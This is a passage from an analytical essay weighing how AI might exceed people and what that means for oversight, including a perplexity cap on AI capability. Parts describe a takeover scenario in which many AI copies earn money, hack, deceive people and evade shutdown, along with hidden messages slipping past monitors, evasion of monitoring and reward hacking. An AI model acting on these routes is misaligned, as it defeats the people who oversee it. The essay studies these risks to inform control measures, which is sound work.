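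This is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI slows down once it has absorbed human knowledge, at least for code. It fits the explosion model better, especially since AI was doing more of the research over the same period. It is weaker evidence for the raw-intelligence account, because a model can get better at predicting code by learning more about how people write it or by reasoning better about what the code does.

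A one-off gain could also explain the change. If AI assistants had made researchers several times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up just as it has, then settle at the new rate or slowly fall back. In an explosion, the rate would keep rising. Less than a year of data is not enough to distinguish a one-off gain from an explosion, and Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period could prove that growth will run away. Knowing how long each new model takes to build would help, and he thinks governments might require laboratories to report this.

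## What a system needs besides knowledge, and what that means for oversight

Faster AI research would change less than people expect if every new drug or machine still took years to test, build and put to use. A system can know everything in print and still lack a measurement that nobody has made, the skill to carry out a procedure, or permission to try it. Better reasoning can overcome only some of these obstacles, so they affect how powerful AI would become on each account. The obstacles also give people chances to check what AI is doing.

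### Measurements and experiments

Clifford Sosin, an investor whom Noah Smith quotes, argues that a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts about the world. This is mostly right about glass, cells and economies, because someone has to measure them, but too strong for mathematics, where reasoning is enough to establish new facts.

Suppose a factory wants to know whether a new way of cooling glass increases the share of each batch that is usable. The number of batches it needs is proportional to

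(σ/δ)²

where σ is how much batches normally vary and δ is the size of the improvement. If both are one percentage point, the factory has to make about 16 batches each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the improvement is only a tenth of a point, it needs about 1,570 batches each way. No amount of thought makes a tiny effect visible in 16 batches. But an engineer who works out why batches vary, and halves the variation, needs only a quarter as many.

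Good judgement saves more time than fast thinking when experiments are slow. A project that takes 20 rounds, each with a month of thinking and three months of testing, lasts 80 months. Instant thinking would shorten it to 60 months. Choosing experiments so well that only five rounds were needed would shorten it to 20, even with no increase in speed. Better reasoning could achieve this, and so could knowing about other people's failed experiments, if anyone had recorded them. Thousands of copies of a system could also run many experiments at once, given enough laboratories, but they couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

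Chaos rules out precise long-range prediction, but a system can often control what it can't predict far ahead if it can measure and respond quickly enough. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained in a simulator had controlled the hot gas, or plasma, in an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting the voltages on its magnets thousands of times a second. The network needed sensors, magnets and a reactor that people had built, but it didn't need to predict the plasma's behaviour far ahead.

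### Skills that nobody has written down

Smith's example of tacit knowledge is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith thinks nobody, including Zeiss's own employees, knows how the company does this. Each employee has a different set of small tricks and may not be aware of using them. He argues that China would have stolen the method if it fitted in a document, and would have paid a few former employees millions to explain it if they could.

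The failure to copy Zeiss is weaker evidence than Smith suggests, because a rival would also need the company's polishing and measuring equipment and its suppliers, which would be hard to get even with complete instructions. But Smith's general point is sound, as DuPont's trouble with artificial silk showed.

Smith thinks AI could overcome this obstacle without being very clever. His example is refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning small chemical tricks that make the work cheap. He imagines American refiners giving workers smart glasses and sensor gloves and putting more sensors around the plant. AI would study the recordings and suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the refiners would keep the ones that worked and try again.

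This would not really capture China's tacit knowledge, because the cameras would be recording workers in American plants, who don't have it. AI would help the Americans discover their own tricks faster, but they would still need enough batches to tell a real improvement from chance. Recordings could help with that by explaining some of the variation between batches. A company that already had the best workers could use Smith's method more directly, to teach its newcomers or open a second factory.

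The best evidence that AI can pass on unwritten skill comes from customer support. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested what to say. Its developers had trained it on records of earlier conversations, including which ones had gone well. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service. The assistant didn't reason better than the best agents, but this is the pattern we would expect if it was spreading their habits.

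Support conversations are unusually easy to learn from, because the whole job is already in text and the result is soon clear. Physical work is harder to record. By late 2025 robotics companies were paying people to film themselves with wearable cameras while they folded towels and did other simple chores, so that robots could learn from the videos. A video of someone polishing a mirror shows how her hands move, but it may leave out the slight vibration by which she knew to stop. A system trained only on the video could copy the movement at the wrong moment, much as a system trained only on which patients got a drug may misjudge what the drug does.

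### Whether advanced manufacturing is mostly a reasoning problem

Some people think a sufficiently good reasoner could skip most of this. In a discussion of Henrich's work, one commenter argued that AI could find a way to manufacture nanobots, machines built on the scale of molecules, largely by thinking. The commenter's reasoning was that we already know the relevant physics and own nearly all the equipment, which would need only slight upgrades or creative uses, and that a good enough mind could work out the rest like a logic puzzle.

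Matthew Barnett had argued the opposite in the same discussion. Humans built their own civilization because no other animal had one worth joining. An AI slightly better than people at accumulating culture would have no reason to start again on its own. It would be "one input to the human economy", like a brilliant professor or a worker who is easy to copy. It could greatly speed up technological development, but through existing laboratories and supply chains, not by suddenly producing a new civilization's worth of technology by itself.

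Knowing the laws of physics is much less helpful than it sounds, because applying them exactly can take an impossible amount of calculation. A full quantum description of 50 particles with two states each requires 2⁵⁰ numbers, about a quadrillion, and every extra particle doubles that. Engineers therefore use approximations and test whether they hold. These can be extremely good. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold, so a problem doesn't necessarily need a laboratory just because the exact calculation is infeasible. The nanobot argument requires approximations this good for every step of building a new kind of machine, including how each part might fail. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it.

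Barnett's argument depends on AI being only slightly better than people, and it becomes less reassuring as AI does more of the work. Smith points out that people can't quickly add more human minds, whereas a company can keep building data centres and robots and reinvest the earnings. A data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant. If machines eventually did most of the research and physical work, AI would still technically be an input to the economy, but people might have little control over what the economy did.

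### Why slow adoption doesn't settle the question

Smith wrote in July 2026 that superintelligence already existed but the world had changed surprisingly little. American productivity growth was fairly strong but not remarkable. AI had not significantly disrupted employment, and there were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade earlier.

Total productivity figures can't show whether AI isn't very capable or is capable but people have been slow to use it. In August 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American workers and estimated that they used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours. The workers' own estimates of the time they saved came to about 1.6% of all working hours, or about 17 minutes for each hour of use. A tool that saved twice as much time per hour of use but was used half as much would have given the same total.

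Separate figures for use and time saved would still leave some doubt. A survey that counts only hours of use would record zero both for a lawyer who avoids AI because it makes mistakes and for one whose firm forbids it. Time savings also may not increase output. If a lawyer finishes a contract in the morning but the other side takes three weeks to reply, the deal closes no sooner.

Electricity shows how long useful technology can take to affect productivity. American cities got their first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of factories' mechanical power. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came mostly in the 1920s, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. The delay was due mainly to the design of the factories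 and had little to do with the quality of the motors.

*To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, an essay on Substack, argues that institutions will slow AI down in the same way. Planning rules, supply chains and politics, for example, hold back clean energy more than a lack of knowledge does. The law may require a person to sign off on a decision, and customers may want someone to blame. A bureaucracy might use a brilliant planning system to better defend what it already intended to do. The essay offers no data. It mentions the most important objection, that organisations built around AI might outcompete the old ones, but sets it aside. Patel's firm of copies, for example, would not need to persuade its middle managers to change.

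The study of support agents avoids some of these problems because it compared agents before and after they got the same tool. Studies like it can measure what AI does for people who use it, but mostly in jobs that employers have already found suitable for AI. So we can't infer from modest growth that AI's abilities are near a ceiling, or from impressive abilities that rapid growth will soon follow.

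### Overpowering people without being cleverer

Slow institutions might protect us less from AI that was trying to take power, since it wouldn't need their approval. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that such AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people either. He assumed only that a very large number of systems with roughly human abilities shared the aim of disempowering humanity.

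Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, for instance, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money through remote work, steal more by hacking, and pay or deceive people into doing physical jobs for them. If they secured somewhere to run that people couldn't easily shut down, they could keep growing.

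The number of copies now looks much less certain. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which he co-founded, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. If each copy needs as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, that amount would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. The real number could be much larger, because a laboratory has far more computing power than one training run uses, and today's models may need less to run than Karnofsky assumed. Still, lower training requirements mean that the first capable system might arrive with fewer copies than he expected.

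The weaker part of Karnofsky's argument is that the copies would work together. Identical copies can make the same mistakes, and teams of current agents often leave problems for someone else to solve. The copies would also depend on people for electricity and spare parts, at least until they had enough robots. However, criminals and armies have coordinated well enough to be dangerous, and several of the failures in agent teams disappeared once somebody gave the teams a leader or a clear rule. The argument doesn't show that a takeover is likely, but it gives good reason to reject the idea that AI is safe as long as no single system reasons better than we do.

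### Whether many minds are easier to oversee than one

*How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth, even if they were no more than simulated people, but argues that the source of their advantage still matters. If it comes mainly from numbers, speed and memory, two ways of controlling AI become more realistic. One is scalable oversight, which lets people supervise systems more capable than themselves, often with help from other AI. The other is boxing, which confines a system so that it can affect the world only through channels that people control.

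A commenter replied that the difference doesn't matter, because a group that is collectively far smarter than any group of people is hard to oversee or confine for the same reasons as a single superior mind.

The author conceded this for a large group of near-human systems that could interact freely for what they would experience as a long time. But people could get useful work from many copies without letting them interact freely. They could try to align each system before it joined a group, which should be easier if the system is not overwhelmingly intelligent. They might also influence the group by choosing its starting conditions, just as a country's early institutions can affect it for centuries. And if progress depended mainly on hardware and data, people could slow it by controlling their supply.

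A rough calculation shows why limiting communication between copies of a system could help people oversee them. Suppose 10,000 copies each think 1,500 words a minute, around ten times as fast as a person speaks, and never stop. Together they produce about 22 billion words of thought a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so it would take about 180,000 people to read everything. If each copy could send the others only 1,000 words a day, about 83 people could read all the messages.

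People wouldn't catch everything, because a short message can hide a plan, and AI would still need to check each copy's private thoughts. Monitors that are copies of the same model might share its blind spots. But if the copies reason about as well as a good expert, another expert can understand any single message that worries her. A much better reasoner might send a message she couldn't evaluate in a year. Harvey had similar trouble with the AI's extension of his own multiplication method.

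The main difficulty with the author's proposal is that restricting communication between copies makes the group safer partly by making it less useful. On the knowledge-use account, much of the system's superiority comes from letting each copy use what the others have learned, so a laboratory competing with others will be tempted to relax the restriction. The commenter is therefore right about a collective that people have already set free. The author has the better argument about the period before that, when people can still decide how many copies to run and what they can share. A single superior mind may have no comparable setting to adjust, although people could still limit its hardware and its contact with the world.

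### The proposal to cap perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggest that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

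Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln p

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to three tokens, its log-perplexity is about 1.07 and its perplexity about 2.9. It was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.9 equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake is costly.

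*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using this measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks other methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a file can use short codes for whatever the model expects. Predicting well can also require understanding. To predict what a program prints, for example, a model may have to work out what the program does.

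He reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the earlier rate of decline at about 0.022 a year. At that rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years. Since February the rate has been about 0.156 a year, and at that rate the same drop would take less than five months.

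Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish its scores but argues that log-perplexity (pretraining loss) misses much of what makes models capable. It measures a model before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan compares four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

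| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak.

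*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch benchmark index to IQ and notes that the size of each step depends on the assumptions used to build the scale. The 12 points between GPT-4.5 and o3 may therefore not represent the same improvement as 12 points elsewhere on the index. But Kaplan's objection depends only on the models being ranked in the right order.

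He also thinks laboratories could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse without making the finished model less capable. Even an honest change can greatly affect the loss, because it depends on how the developer divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a passage of 250 tokens, for a total of 225. If a new method divides the same passage into 225 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss rises to 1.00, which is a bigger difference than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

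Finally, Kaplan worries that a cap would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for exploiting mistakes in its training tasks. Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measures, so these objections apply mainly to relying on it alone. It could still be a useful warning sign, particularly if outside auditors checked how laboratories calculated it.

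### What a cap would mean on each account

Perplexity is an awkward measure for setting a limit on how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI was superhuman before it could reliably do school mathematics. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need evidence about what models at each score can do, and Pachocki's scores come from one company's models on one company's code.

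Perplexity partly measures how much a model has learned from human work, but it describes only one model, and the knowledge-use account attributes superiority largely to what many copies do together. Ten thousand copies have the same perplexity as one, even if they run ten times as fast, share their notes or get access to a private library of failed experiments. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still become part of a superintelligent collective. Preventing this would take limits on computing power, copies and communication, much like those *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests.

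The raw-intelligence account gives a different reason to doubt a cap on how well models predict text. Better reasoning often improves prediction, so a cap might delay a superior mind that came from pretraining, but it could miss one that learned mainly from the results of its own actions. In DeepMind's work on Go, the network that was better at predicting professionals' moves was the weaker player, so a test of predicting human moves would have restricted the wrong system. Perplexity also doesn't measure the benefit of thinking before answering, which was much of the point of o1 and o3.

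Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's abilities, of whether it can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Testing for evasion makes sense whether the system is one brilliant reasoner or a crowd of ordinary ones, since people lose control of either if they can't see what it is doing. Only the test of research speed would fully count the work of a collective. But a laboratory can measure that speed-up only by putting the system to work on AI research, so by the time the result was alarming, the system might already have helped to build its successor.
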